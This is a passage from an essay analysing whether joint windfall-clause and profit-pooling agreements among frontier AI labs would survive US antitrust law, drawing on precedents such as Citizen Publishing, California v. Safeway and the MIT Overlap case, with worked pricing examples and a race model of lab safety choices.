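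A trigger based on the labs' combined profits is riskier, because growth at A could then make B and C liable to pay, so all three would have a reason to want total profits to stay below the trigger. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) finds a similar problem in proposals for a shared auditor that would tell every lab to stop work when one lab's model failed a safety test. Each lab would sign only with the auditor, but one lab's result would still limit another's output. A trigger tied to a technical milestone, such as the release of a model that can do most human jobs, would give all the labs a reason to delay that release. If they discussed the delay, they would be close to an agreement on output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se.

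A *cap on investors' returns* is among the most dangerous terms, though it may look the most public-spirited. If an investor puts $1 billion into a lab that has a 5% chance of returning 100 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, the investment is worth $5 billion on average. With returns capped at 20 times, it is worth $1 billion, so the investor can expect no gain. A lab that imposes the cap alone must offer something in exchange, such as a larger stake, or lose the investor to a rival with a higher cap. OpenAI, acting alone, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019 and later abandoned the cap. If A, B and C all agree on 20 times, the investor cannot bargain with one by threatening to accept a higher cap from another.

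The labs would then be buyers of capital who had agreed on what to pay for it. Antitrust law protects sellers, as well as buyers, from such agreements. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), sugar refiners adopted a common formula for paying beet growers, and the Supreme Court held that the growers could sue. The labs might reply that investors can always buy shares in oil or chip companies, so three labs cannot control the price of capital. That is a good argument under the rule of reason, but courts do not consider it under the per se rule. The labs could instead argue that the per se rule should not apply because judges have no experience with agreements like theirs. Felstead notes that this is one reason courts sometimes decline to apply the rule. The argument might work, but few general counsels would want to rely on it.

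A *share reserved for staff* raises the same problem in the market for labour. If the pact caps employees' share of each windfall at 5%, the labs have agreed to limit part of their staff's pay. Each lab could still raise salaries to compensate, but the wholesalers in *Catalano* could likewise have cut the price of beer, and that did not protect them from liability. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, and in April 2025 a federal jury in Nevada convicted a home-care executive of fixing nurses' wages. AI labs also compete unusually hard for staff. Felstead cites a package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one Apple engineer. Employees would be less likely to sue over a guaranteed minimum share, but it would still be an agreement on pay. The labs can avoid the problem by leaving staff out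 of the pact.

A *ban on giving to named groups* resembles a boycott, although the comparison is often weak. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to condemn every joint refusal to deal and looked for signs such as market power or control over something the excluded business needed to compete. Anthropic has said shares held by its fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. Three labs could probably adopt that rule together, since a campaign committee does not compete with them and has many other donors.

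If the banned group were instead a non-profit that gives away its own AI models, the labs would be agreeing to withhold money from a competitor. The rule of reason still seems the likely test, because a business has no general duty to fund its rivals and a group that can raise money elsewhere would have trouble proving harm. If the labs also agreed not to sell the group computing power that it could not get elsewhere, the per se rule would become a real possibility.

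*Audits* may be necessary because each lab will want to know that the others are paying. Hua and Belfield list unpublished information that competitors should not exchange, including costs, margins, production capacity, research programmes and product plans. Such information helps each company predict what the others will do, and helps a cartel catch members who cheat. US courts generally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, unless it is part of an agreement to fix prices. A forecast of next year's windfall is more dangerous than last year's accounts because it reveals how much a lab expects to sell and at what margin.

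The usual solution is to have an outsider handle the information. *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission* (Abbott 2026), a response by the agency's former general counsel, recommends independent administrators, aggregated data and controls on access. For the pact, an accounting firm could examine each lab separately and tell the charitable trust only what that lab owes. This would not keep profits secret, since anyone with the schedule could calculate from a payment of $264 billion that the profit was $2,526 billion. But it would reveal only one total after the year had ended, which listed companies publish anyway. However, Felstead (2026) observes that the features that would make a joint pause effective, such as verification and penalties for defecting, also help to prove that an agreement exists, and the same is true of a giving pact.

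The labs could try to defend any of these terms as an ancillary restraint, but they would first need a legitimate joint project. A promise that each lab will make its own donations hardly counts as one. A shared fund with its own staff is a better candidate. The labs could then argue that common minimum contributions stop any lab from taking credit while the others pay. They could not easily explain why the fund needs a limit on employees' pay. A court might also require the project's benefits to be benefits to competition, in which case a charitable purpose would not be enough to justify the restraint.

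### Joint donations that already exist

AI companies already give money jointly, though on a much smaller scale than any windfall. Felstead lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models and develop standard ways of testing them.

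The fund seems easy to defend because it sets no common share of profit, pays for research that any developer may find useful, and is too small to replace the companies' separate spending. Anthropic alone has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, about twenty times the fund's original size. If anyone sued, the companies could point to a real joint project, and the plaintiff would have to identify customers harmed by it.

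The harder issue is who chooses the grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum has managed the fund directly since then, so the decisions are now closer to the competitors who supplied the money. The forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports a rigorous review of over 100 competitive proposals, which is some protection against favouritism.

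Direct management does not make the fund unlawful, but some uses of it would be hard to justify. The companies might use meetings about grants to compare unreleased models. They might agree not to pay for safety research outside the fund, which would reduce the number of potential buyers from four to one. Or they might finance a test that only large developers could afford to pass, then press customers to require it. None of this appears to have happened. The ancillary restraints doctrine would not protect such conduct, because it is not necessary for running a grant programme.

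In the second example, the recipients are also potential customers. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Gecker reports that Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. The total is $23 million, or less than $60 per teacher. In return, the companies get a chance to introduce their products to schools. OpenAI promises participants priority access to its technology and credits for building tools with it in *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025).

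Several facts about the academy help the companies against an antitrust claim. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, told Gecker that the union had approached the companies. The contributions differ by a factor of 25, which is hard to reconcile with an agreed formula. Teachers, not donors, design the courses, and the union owns the materials. A competitor that complained of exclusion would also have to explain why teachers at one session in San Antonio used Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, although Google was not among the three companies Gecker lists as funding the academy.

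The academy later added terms that do exclude some companies. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a binding contract with each of the academy's AI vendors. Companies that cannot meet its requirements may not serve the academy, and those that serve it must also offer the standard's main protections to any school district that asks. AFT (2026) announced the standard jointly with Microsoft in September, after what the union called months of intense negotiations. In November, AFT (2026) announced that Anthropic had also signed a binding agreement.

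A small vendor could complain that a large competitor helped write rules that the small vendor cannot afford to follow. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask who imposed the rules and why. A buyer may insist on privacy for its students and may negotiate with a big supplier first. The complaint would be much stronger if Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had drafted the rules among themselves and handed them to the union.

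The companies have also continued to compete for teachers outside the academy. Microsoft gave the National Education Association, a larger union, $325,000 for a separate training programme, and promised free Copilot tools to every school district in Washington state. If the academy's donors had agreed to give to teachers only through the academy, or to match one another's free credits, they would have restrained competition for schools, even if they called the money a donation.

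## Sharing profits among the companies themselves

Profit pooling differs from the terms discussed so far because the labs pay one another rather than outsiders. This gives each lab less reason to keep its prices low.

### Why pooling raises prices and giving does not

Suppose labs A and B sell competing subscriptions. Each lab's sales equal 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Serving a customer costs nothing, so profit is price times sales. If both labs charge 40, each sells 60 subscriptions and earns 2,400. If A cuts its price to 35, it sells 70 and earns 2,450, while B's profit falls to 2,200.

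If A gives half its profit to charity, cutting its price still pays, because A keeps 1,225 instead of 1,200. If the two labs pool half their profits, the price cut leaves A with half of 2,450 and half of 2,200, or 2,325. That is less than the 2,400 it had before, so A leaves its price at 40.

If A charges *p* and B charges *r*, A's profit is *p*(100 − 2*p* + *r*). A small increase in *p* changes that profit at the rate 100 − 4*p* + *r*, which is zero at A's best price. B is in the same position, so the two prices end up equal. Substituting *p* for *r* gives 100 − 3*p* = 0, so both prices settle at 33.3.

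A lab that gives a share *t* of its profit to outsiders keeps (1 − *t*) of it. The rate becomes (1 − *t*)(100 − 4*p* + *r*), which is zero at the same price as before. The price also stays the same under the tiered 2020 schedule, or any other schedule that lets a lab keep more when it earns more.

If each lab pays a share *s* of its profit to the other, A receives (1 − *s*) times its own profit plus *s* times B's. When A raises its price, some customers move to B, and B's profit grows at the rate *r*. A's best price therefore solves (1 − *s*)(100 − 4*p* + *r*) + *sr* = 0. If both labs charge the same price, *p* = 100(1 − *s*)/(3 − 4*s*).

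| Share of profit pooled | Price | Subscriptions sold by each lab | Profit of each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 |
| 10% | 34.6 | 65.4 | 2,263 |
| 20% | 36.4 | 63.6 | 2,314 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 2,500 |

At 50%, the labs charge what a monopolist that owned both would charge, although neither has promised the other anything about prices. Because the labs are identical, their payments to each other cancel out, so an auditor who looked only at net transfers would find none, even though customers were paying 50% more. The same arithmetic applies when rivals own shares in one another.

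A lab's pricing depends on how much of each extra dollar of profit it keeps, not on the average share it pays. Under the 2020 schedule, a lab with $2,526 billion in profit pays about a tenth of the total but 20% of each extra dollar. If two labs in that bracket paid the money to each other, the price in this example would settle at 36.4 instead of 34.6.

*Strategic Profit Sharing between Firms* (2010) finds that a company can sometimes gain by unilaterally giving profits to a rival, which allows a partial form of collusion. In this example, if A paid B 10% of its profit and got nothing back, both prices would rise slightly, but A would keep only about 2,027 instead of 2,222. A would therefore want a promise from B in return, and that exchange of promises is an agreement under section 1.

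An agreement to donate profits can also pool them unintentionally. Suppose companies A and B promise charity a fixed total and split it in proportion to their profits. When B earns more, A owes less, so A gains from B's success. If the total is a fifth of their combined profit, prices rise as much as if the companies had pooled 10%. They can avoid this if each owes a percentage of its own profit, whatever the others earn. They should also avoid recipients that would pass the money to a competitor, such as a school programme that must spend A's donations on B's models.

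### The Tucson newspapers

The leading American case on pooling concerns the Star and the Citizen, the only daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona. Before 1940 they competed vigorously. The Star made about $26,000 a year, and the Citizen lost about $24,000. They then signed a 25-year agreement, later extended to 1990. Each kept its own newsroom, while a jointly owned company ran the rest of the business. The papers set their subscription and advertising rates together, divided all profits by an agreed ratio, and promised not to start competing businesses in the county. Their combined pre-tax profit rose from $27,531 in 1940 to $1,727,217 in 1964, although Tucson was also growing fast.

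In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld an order that ended the joint pricing, the pooling and the promise not to compete. It considered the section 1 violations plain enough for the government to win on them without a trial. It wrote that pooling profits by an inflexible ratio "at least reduces incentives to compete" for readers and advertisers. Because the newspapers had also fixed prices, the case did not test what would happen to companies that pooled profits but set prices separately. The table suggests that this difference shouldn't matter much, at least when the pooled share is large.

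The papers' main defence was that the Citizen had been failing. The Court replied that this defence applied only to a company with little hope of recovery and no other possible buyer, and the Citizen's owners had never tried to sell. It also asked why the Star would have agreed to share profits with a paper that was about to collapse. A leading lab that offered to share its profits with a struggling competitor would have to answer the same question, because it would have little reason to pay a rival that was about to disappear.

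Nearly two dozen pairs of newspapers had similar arrangements, and Congress protected them with the *Newspaper Preservation Act* (1970). The Act allows papers to set rates jointly and divide revenue if they keep separate newsrooms and editorial policies. An arrangement that predated the Act qualified if, when it began, no more than one of the papers was likely to remain financially sound. A new arrangement needs the Attorney General's prior written consent, and the weaker paper must be in probable danger of failing. Congress also allowed papers that had already lost in court to revive their arrangements if they met the test for older ones.

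Newspapers could still lose the exemption. In 1990 the Attorney General approved an agreement that gave the Las Vegas Review-Journal 90% of joint profits and the struggling Las Vegas Sun 10%. The papers adopted a new formula in 2005 and sent it to the Justice Department, but never obtained the Attorney General's consent. The department investigated for almost three years and closed the matter without action, but in *Las Vegas Sun, Inc. v. Adelson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held the 2005 agreement unlawful and unenforceable.

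The Supreme Court declined to hear the Sun's appeal in February 2026, and in April the Review-Journal stopped printing its rival, as Hill (2026) reported in *Why one Las Vegas newspaper just stopped printing its rival*. The agreement between the two papers was the last of its kind in the country. AI labs have no such antitrust exemption, and a lab that came to depend on a competitor's payments might not be able to get a court to make the competitor keep paying.

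### The supermarket strike

Courts have been less severe about temporary pooling. In 2003, supermarket chains in Southern California were preparing to negotiate with a union. They feared that the union would strike against one chain at a time, sending its customers to the others until the chain gave in. Albertsons, Ralphs, Vons and Food 4 Less therefore agreed that any chain whose sales rose above its usual share during a strike would pay the others 15% of the excess.

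An executive explained that the 15% figure was an estimate of the profit on each additional dollar of sales, so a chain that gained customers from the strike was supposed to hand over roughly all the extra profit. The strike lasted about four and a half months. The union soon withdrew its pickets from Ralphs, which paid $83.5 million to Vons and $62.5 million to Albertsons. At 15%, those payments imply that Ralphs sold about $970 million more than its usual share.

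California sued and asked the courts to condemn the agreement per se or after a quick look. In *California v. Safeway, Inc.* (2011), eight of the eleven Ninth Circuit judges who heard the case rejected the chains' claim that labour law protected the agreement. But a majority also refused to condemn it without a full inquiry. The majority distinguished the Tucson case partly because the pooling would end two weeks after the strike did, on a date nobody could predict. Each chain therefore still had reason to keep its shoppers, who might not return after switching.

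The chains also had competitors outside the agreement, such as Costco and Trader Joe's. The chains' combined share of grocery sales was 54% to 65% around Los Angeles and 67% to 76% around San Diego. The court required California to prove harm under the rule of reason, which the state had already agreed not to attempt, so the case ended without a ruling that the agreement was lawful.

Several judges doubted the majority's economics. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but had "strong doubts" that the chains still had the same incentive to compete. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, joined by two colleagues, would have condemned the agreement. He thought a short duration and outside competitors could reduce the harm but not remove it. He quoted an 1889 Kentucky decision about two steamboat companies that shared profits in fixed proportions. Neither company had promised to charge a particular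 fare, but the court said "either could extort with impunity" because the other would share the proceeds. Brunell notes in *Ninth Circuit Gets It Half Right* that the American Antitrust Institute had also urged quick-look condemnation.

Adding a third lab to the pricing example supports Reinhardt's point about outside competitors. Suppose each lab's sales equal 100, minus twice its own price, plus half of each rival's price. All three charge 33.3 without pooling, but 50 if they split their profits equally. If only A and B split theirs, they charge 39.1, and C, which is not part of the agreement, can then raise its price to 34.8. Competition from C prevents about two-thirds of the price increase that A and B would make if all three pooled profits, but customers still pay more than they would without pooling.

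The example involves no future customers to compete for, so it does not answer the majority's argument about duration, which seems the stronger of its two grounds. That argument would not help labs that planned to pool windfalls for decades. Their arrangement would look much more like the one in Tucson, even if Chinese developers and smaller American ones did not join.

*Safeway* would be more useful to labs that wanted to insure one another against a temporary shutdown. Suppose A takes its main model offline for three months to fix a dangerous flaw, and B and C have promised to give A the extra profit they earn meanwhile. A would find it easier to act responsibly, and B and C would still want to keep their new customers afterwards. The labs could cite *Safeway* to argue for the rule of reason, though they might still lose under it. They would also have to explain why ordinary insurance would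 not be enough.

### The reward for research

Giving profits to outsiders doesn't change a lab's most profitable price, but it can discourage research as well as new data centres. Suppose a research programme costs $30 billion and has a one in ten chance of earning $400 billion. Its average return is $40 billion, so it is worth funding. If the lab has promised away 30% of any windfall, the average return falls to $28 billion, which is less than the programme costs, and the lab drops it.

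The problem arises because the lab pays for research years before it has a windfall, and bears the whole loss if the research fails. A clause could largely avoid this by letting the lab first recover its research spending, including spending on failed projects. But it would raise less money for the public and be harder to audit. A joint promise makes the problem worse, as it does for data centres, because there may be no rival left to run the programme.

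### A race with a windfall clause

The race model by Bova and colleagues offers a reason to welcome slower research. Each lab has a *capability*, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. The lab chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions take time, so the lab's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest lab wins. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets a prize worth 1 and every other lab gets 1 minus the enmity. If there is a disaster, every lab gets nothing.

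In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2, enmity was 0.8, and the chance of avoiding disaster was only 25%. If the leader chose a safety level of 50% instead, the other lab could overtake it by choosing just under 30%. Winning would be worth about 0.30 to the other lab and losing only 0.10 (0.2 × 0.5), so it would choose the lower safety level and win. If the leader chooses 25%, the other lab can win only with a safety level below 5%. Winning is then worth at most 0.05, the same as losing. The leader doesn't choose a level above 25% because that would give the other lab a reason to overtake.

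With half the prize going to causes both labs like fairly well, that limit rose to 45%. Bova and colleagues also calculate which pledge the leader would prefer once everyone's capability is known. In this example, it is about 79% of the prize, the smallest pledge that makes disaster impossible. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.84, because it prefers a safe prize that goes mostly to good causes over a one-in-four chance of keeping everything. A lab so far ahead that it already takes full care has no selfish reason to sign a clause.

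Labs might also sign before anyone knows who will lead. Bova and colleagues consider two labs with an enmity of 0.5, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, their formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each lab. If the winner had to give everything away, neither lab would have a reason to cut corners. Both would gain as long as they regarded the profits going to the causes as less than 42% as bad as disaster.

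With three labs, the chance of disaster without a clause rises to 32%, and the labs would accept causes up to 54% as bad as disaster. In that case, they would prefer the clause even if they liked its causes less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues conclude that labs have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. They also find that labs would rarely want to abandon a clause they had agreed to early once they learned who was ahead, though the leader would often want to weaken it.

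These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that a lab's capability is fixed from the start and that racing costs nothing, so a lab keeps racing even if it must give away the whole prize. A real lab in that position would probably stop buying computers, for the same reason that the lab in the previous example dropped its $30 billion programme. The model also assumes that every windfall comes with a risk of disaster and that a disaster hurts all labs equally. The model is therefore evidence about how careful labs would be, but not about how much research they would do.

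In the model, safety and speed trade off one for one. If the leader's capability is 1, raising its safety from 25% to 45% lowers its speed from 0.75 to 0.55. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 55%, but the leader is more than a quarter slower, so customers wait longer for better products. The subscribers in *Buist* complain of that kind of harm. They and a safety researcher could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the delay is a harm or the purpose of the agreement.

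Pooling profits could also make the race safer. If the labs agreed to split the profits equally whoever won, none would lose money by coming second, and a lab that cared only about money would have no reason to cut corners. But the labs would still be sharing profits after the race, while selling to the same customers, so they would have the same incentive to raise prices that the Tucson newspapers had. A windfall clause that pays outsiders can make the race safer without giving the labs a stake in one another's sales.

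## Whether a public purpose can justify the agreement

A judge could accept that a joint windfall clause would make the AI race safer, or lift millions of people out of poverty, and still hold it unlawful. The labs' most natural defence would be that Section 1 covers only restraints of "trade or commerce", and giving money to good causes is not commerce. They would also argue that, even if Section 1 does cover joint giving, the good that the giving does should justify the agreement.

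US courts have repeatedly refused to let a worthy purpose override the Sherman Act. It is less clear whether giving counts as commerce. That depends on what is given, who receives it, and what the donors get in return.

### Worthy purposes in the Supreme Court

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to quote a price until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held the ban unlawful without asking whether the danger was real. It would not accept a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had decided that competition generally benefits buyers in quality and safety as well as price, so engineers who disagreed had to persuade Congress.

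That ruling makes it harder to defend a joint clause with the race model of Bova and colleagues. They argue that labs competing for a huge prize will skimp on safety, which is the engineers' argument applied to a much larger danger. The labs could still try to show that their agreement gives customers a better product, but they could not argue that customers are better off when rivals compete less hard.

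*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved more sympathetic defendants, a group of about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly represented people charged with crimes who were too poor to hire a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city paid more, and it soon raised both rates to $35. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the increase got poor defendants better representation. It still held that the boycott was price fixing and illegal per se.

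In *Alston*, the college sports case, the NCAA asked for lenient treatment because its members exist to educate people. All nine justices refused, and the Court said it had regularly turned down defendants who argued that their restraints served "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition". It suggested that the NCAA ask Congress for an exemption instead.

The labs could reply that the engineers and lawyers were protecting their own incomes, whereas labs that sign a windfall clause are giving income up. That difference might make a judge more reluctant to use the per se rule. But it would not justify a term that raised prices, because a subscriber who pays $2 more a month is still worse off even if the lab gives the $2 to a hospital.

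*Alston* also left open whether a benefit in one market can excuse harm in another. The NCAA had defended a limit on what athletes receive by claiming that it benefited viewers of college sports, a different market from the athletes'. Some outside economists told the Court that such a benefit cannot excuse the harm, but neither side had raised the objection, and the Court did not decide it. A lab that wanted a court to weigh benefits to the world's poor against harm to its subscribers would be asking the court to go much further, because people who receive donations are not taking part in a market.

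### How nine universities shared out student aid

The closest American precedent concerns an agreement among universities about which students to help and by how much. In 1958 MIT and the eight Ivy League universities formed the Overlap Group, named for the applicants whom more than one of them had admitted. *Ivy League Price-Fixing* (2006) traces the group to meetings in the 1950s at which universities agreed not to bid for star athletes, and then discussed doing the same for star students.

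The federal appeals court decision in *U.S. v. Brown University* (3d Cir. 1993) describes how the arrangement worked. The universities agreed to give aid only to students who needed it, which ruled out merit scholarships. They adopted a common formula for what each family could afford. Because the formula still left room for differences, they also met every April to agree on the family contribution for each applicant they shared. According to *Ivy League Price-Fixing*, they ignored differences in grants of up to $500.

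The Overlap colleges' common formula was less generous than the one Congress had written for federal aid. Suppose parents can afford $20,000 a year for two children, one at a $25,000 college and one at a $15,000 college. The federal formula split the money evenly, assigning $10,000 to each child. The Overlap formula split it in proportion to cost, so the family owed the more expensive college $12,500, and that college could offer $2,500 less aid. The Overlap formula also included a contribution from divorced parents without custody, which the federal formula did not.

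The universities enforced the arrangement too. When Princeton began offering $1,000 research grants to strong students in the 1980s, the others complained that these were scholarships in disguise, and Princeton ended the programme.

MIT defended the agreement by arguing that aid money is limited. Suppose two universities each have $40,000 to spend, and both have admitted a brilliant student from a comfortable family and a poor student who needs the full $40,000. If they bid for the brilliant student, each might offer her $15,000, leaving the poor student $15,000 short. The agreement stops the bidding, so the brilliant student pays more and the poor one can afford to enrol, while the universities spend the same amount.

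The Justice Department sued the eight Ivy League universities and MIT in May 1991. The Ivy League universities settled and promised not to collaborate on aid, though many insisted they had done nothing unlawful, MIT News reported. MIT went to trial. Its lawyer complained that the government saw the institute as "indistinguishable from a manufacturer of toaster ovens", according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (1992). The government's lawyer answered that nothing is more commercial than the price an organisation charges.

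In 1992 the trial judge ruled for the government after a "quick look" analysis. On appeal, the majority held that giving aid is commerce because it is "part and parcel" of setting tuition, as MIT News' *Vest Hopes for Fresh Look at Antitrust Aid Case* quotes the ruling. A student who owes $25,000 and receives $10,000 in aid pays $15,000, and the universities had agreed on that figure. But MIT won on the method of analysis. The judges declined to apply the per se rule "given the institutional context", held that a quick look was not enough either, and sent the case back for a full inquiry under the rule of reason.

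The majority also wrote that MIT's non-profit status and social aims would "influence" whether the conduct was unlawful. A broad reading would let any good cause count, which is hard to reconcile with *Alston*. A narrower reading fits better with how the judges dealt with *Professional Engineers*. The engineers had wanted to keep clients from making a choice the engineers considered unwise, whereas MIT said Overlap gave poor students a choice they would not otherwise have had. Under the narrower reading, the benefit counted because it went to people buying an education in the same market. The lower court would still have had to consider whether a less restrictive arrangement could provide the same benefit.

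It never did. The Justice Department and MIT settled in December 1993, so no court has decided whether Overlap was lawful.

The labs could draw an argument from each half of the ruling, but they could not easily make both. If they give to strangers, they can argue that the Third Circuit's reason for finding commerce does not apply, since a grant to a refugee camp is not part of anyone's subscription price. But they then lose the argument that saved MIT from immediate defeat, because the refugees are not customers gaining a wider choice of AI models. If they give free AI to schools, they can claim to widen choice, but they are plainly engaged in commerce. Either way, they would be arguing as profit-seeking businesses, without the institutional context that impressed the Third Circuit.

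### Where charity ends and commerce begins

Judge Joseph Weis, dissenting in *United States v. Brown University*, thought the Sherman Act did not apply because the agreement was not "commerce". He recalled that Senator Sherman had seen no need to exempt temperance societies from his bill, because he did not think it covered them any more than churches or schoolhouses. Borrowing an example from a leading antitrust treatise, Weis added that two philanthropists would not be illegally dividing a market if they agreed that one would care for the homeless on the east side of town and the other on the west side.

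He then made the example more like Overlap by supposing that the philanthropists also agree on a formula based on income and family size. He thought this would still be charity, and that it "would make no difference that the two philanthropists were business competitors". This is the best judicial support for the three-lab pact, since it describes rivals who agree on how much to give and to whom. It comes from a dissent, but the majority did not need to disagree with it, because the philanthropists sell nothing to the homeless, while MIT sold an education to the students it helped.

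Weis borrowed a test from tax law, which treats a payment as a gift if the giver doesn't expect a matching return. The labs would sometimes fail this test. He described a 1971 case about discounts that the sewing-machine company Singer gave to charities and to schools that taught sewing. The court treated the school discounts as business, because Singer expected pupils to buy its machines later, and the charity discounts as gifts, although they improved Singer's image. Free chatbots for high schools look much more like the school discounts, while cash for malaria nets looks like the charity discounts. The good publicity a lab would get from paying for nets should not turn the payment into commerce.

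Courts have recognised other activity that falls outside commerce. In 1970 an appeals court declined to apply the Act to a college accrediting body that had refused to accredit a for-profit college. In 1980 another held that the National Organization for Women could lawfully organise a convention boycott of Missouri to press the state to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment. The defendants in those cases were not competing businesses. A court is likely to look harder for a commercial motive when the defendants are three companies that sell similar products.

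*Virginia Vermiculite v. W.R. Grace* (1998) involved a donation with an obvious public purpose. Grace and a smaller company, Virginia Vermiculite, both produced vermiculite, a mineral used in insulation and potting soil. Grace did not mine in Virginia, but it owned deposits in the county where Virginia Vermiculite had its mine. Grace gave land containing vermiculite to a local preservation group on terms that barred mining. Virginia Vermiculite claimed that the purpose was to keep it from acquiring the deposits. The trial judge dismissed the antitrust claims against the preservation group, but the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, reinstated them. It held that the test is whether the transaction is commercial, regardless of whether the party is. The group had received valuable land in exchange for a promise not to mine it, and such an exchange is commercial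 even if one side wants only to protect a historic landscape.

The preservation group eventually won in 2002, when the same court held that the donation was not the kind of joint action section 1 covers, because it had not combined decisions that competition would otherwise have kept separate. Grace could have left its own land unmined without anyone's help, and the group would not have opened a mine. This reasoning protects a single lab that donates to a charity, even on restrictive terms, but it does not protect labs A, B and C from a claim about their promises to one another, because those promises combine the decisions of competitors.

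The case also shows how a condition can turn a gift into a commercial deal. If the three labs gave $10 billion to a university on condition that it never release an AI model of its own, the university would be accepting money to stay out of their market, even if the labs called the payment a donation.

### What Congress allowed, and the suits that followed

While the case against MIT was still in court, Congress passed a temporary law that allowed universities to agree on general principles for aid but not to discuss individual students. In 1994 it replaced that law with section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act. Universities that admitted all their students without regard to ability to pay ("need-blind" admission) could agree to give aid only for need and to use common principles for measuring need and a common application form. They could exchange some financial data through an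 independent third party. They still could not agree on what to offer a particular applicant.

Congress renewed the exemption several times and then let it expire on 30 September 2022. The 568 Presidents Group, a group of universities that had relied on it for more than twenty years, disbanded soon afterwards.

Former students had already sued the group's members in Chicago in January 2022, in a case that eventually included seventeen universities. They alleged that a shared method for calculating need, the "Consensus Approach", had reduced aid and raised the price of attendance. The universities argued that the exemption protected them. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the students replied that some members had not admitted everyone need-blind, because they had favoured the children of wealthy past or potential donors.

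Brown argued that it could not lose the exemption over another member's breach of the condition if Brown did not know about the breach. The Justice Department sided with the students, arguing in a brief that the exemption does not cover an agreement with any school that fails the condition. In its view, a member's "actual knowledge" of the others' policies is irrelevant (quoted in The Brown Daily Herald, 2022). The judge let the case proceed.

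In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case before trial, finding that a jury could reasonably conclude that the universities had created the approach "at least in part to avoid bidding wars". Berger Montague's *Henry, et al. v. Brown University, et al* (2026), an announcement by one of the students' law firms, reports that twelve universities had settled for almost $320 million. The remaining five are Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania.

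The students' economist estimated damages of $685 million. Tripled, that is $2.055 billion, consistent with the figure of about $2 billion in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Litigation drags on in $2 billion price-fixing lawsuit against Penn* (2026). Courts subtract settlements after tripling, which would leave about $1.7 billion, and any one of the five remaining defendants could have to pay all of it. The smallest lab in a three-lab pact would also risk having to pay the full amount left after settlements.

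The judge certified a class of 74,000 students on 1 June, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Henry et al v. Brown University et al* (2026). On 24 August an appeals court agreed to hear the universities' challenge to that order, as The Cornell Daily Sun reported in *Cornell, Four Other Universities May Appeal Class Certification* (2026). The judge has since postponed the trial, which was due to start in November, until the appeal is over, according to Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*.

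Courts dismissed two other suits at the outset. One accused dozens of colleges of agreeing to count the income of parents without custody, a rule the Overlap Group had used decades earlier. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed it but left the plaintiffs free to try again, The Cornell Daily Sun (2025) reported. The complaint did not show that the colleges had told one another what they planned to offer a particular student. The other challenged the Ivy League's agreement not to give athletic scholarships. An appeals court affirmed its dismissal in April 2026 because the athletes had not defined a plausible market. The law firm Fisher Phillips stresses that the court did not rule on whether the agreement was lawful.

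The universities' experience should worry labs that hope to rely on their good intentions. The 568 Group had a public purpose and a statute written for it, yet its members have paid hundreds of millions of dollars without a jury finding that they did anything wrong. Part of the trouble was that each university's protection under the statute depended on how its competitors ran their admissions. Similarly, if a statute protected a giving pact only while every lab honoured some promise, a lab could lose its protection because another had broken that promise without its knowledge.

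### The gift annuity suit

Congress has also protected an agreement among charities. A *charitable gift annuity* is partly a gift and partly a purchase. A 70-year-old might give a charity $100,000 and receive $7,000 a year for life, after which the charity keeps whatever is left. For decades, a body now called the American Council on Gift Annuities had published suggested maximum rates, and most charities used them.

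In the mid-1990s a relative of a Texas donor sued the Council and a Lutheran foundation, claiming among other things that the common rates were price fixing. The claim made economic sense, because if every charity offers 7%, a donor can't get 8% by shopping around, which costs the donor in this example $1,000 a year. The charities thought it absurd to compare them to a cartel, because people who want the highest income buy annuities from insurance companies. They also feared that without common rates, charities would outbid one another until little of each gift was left for charity.

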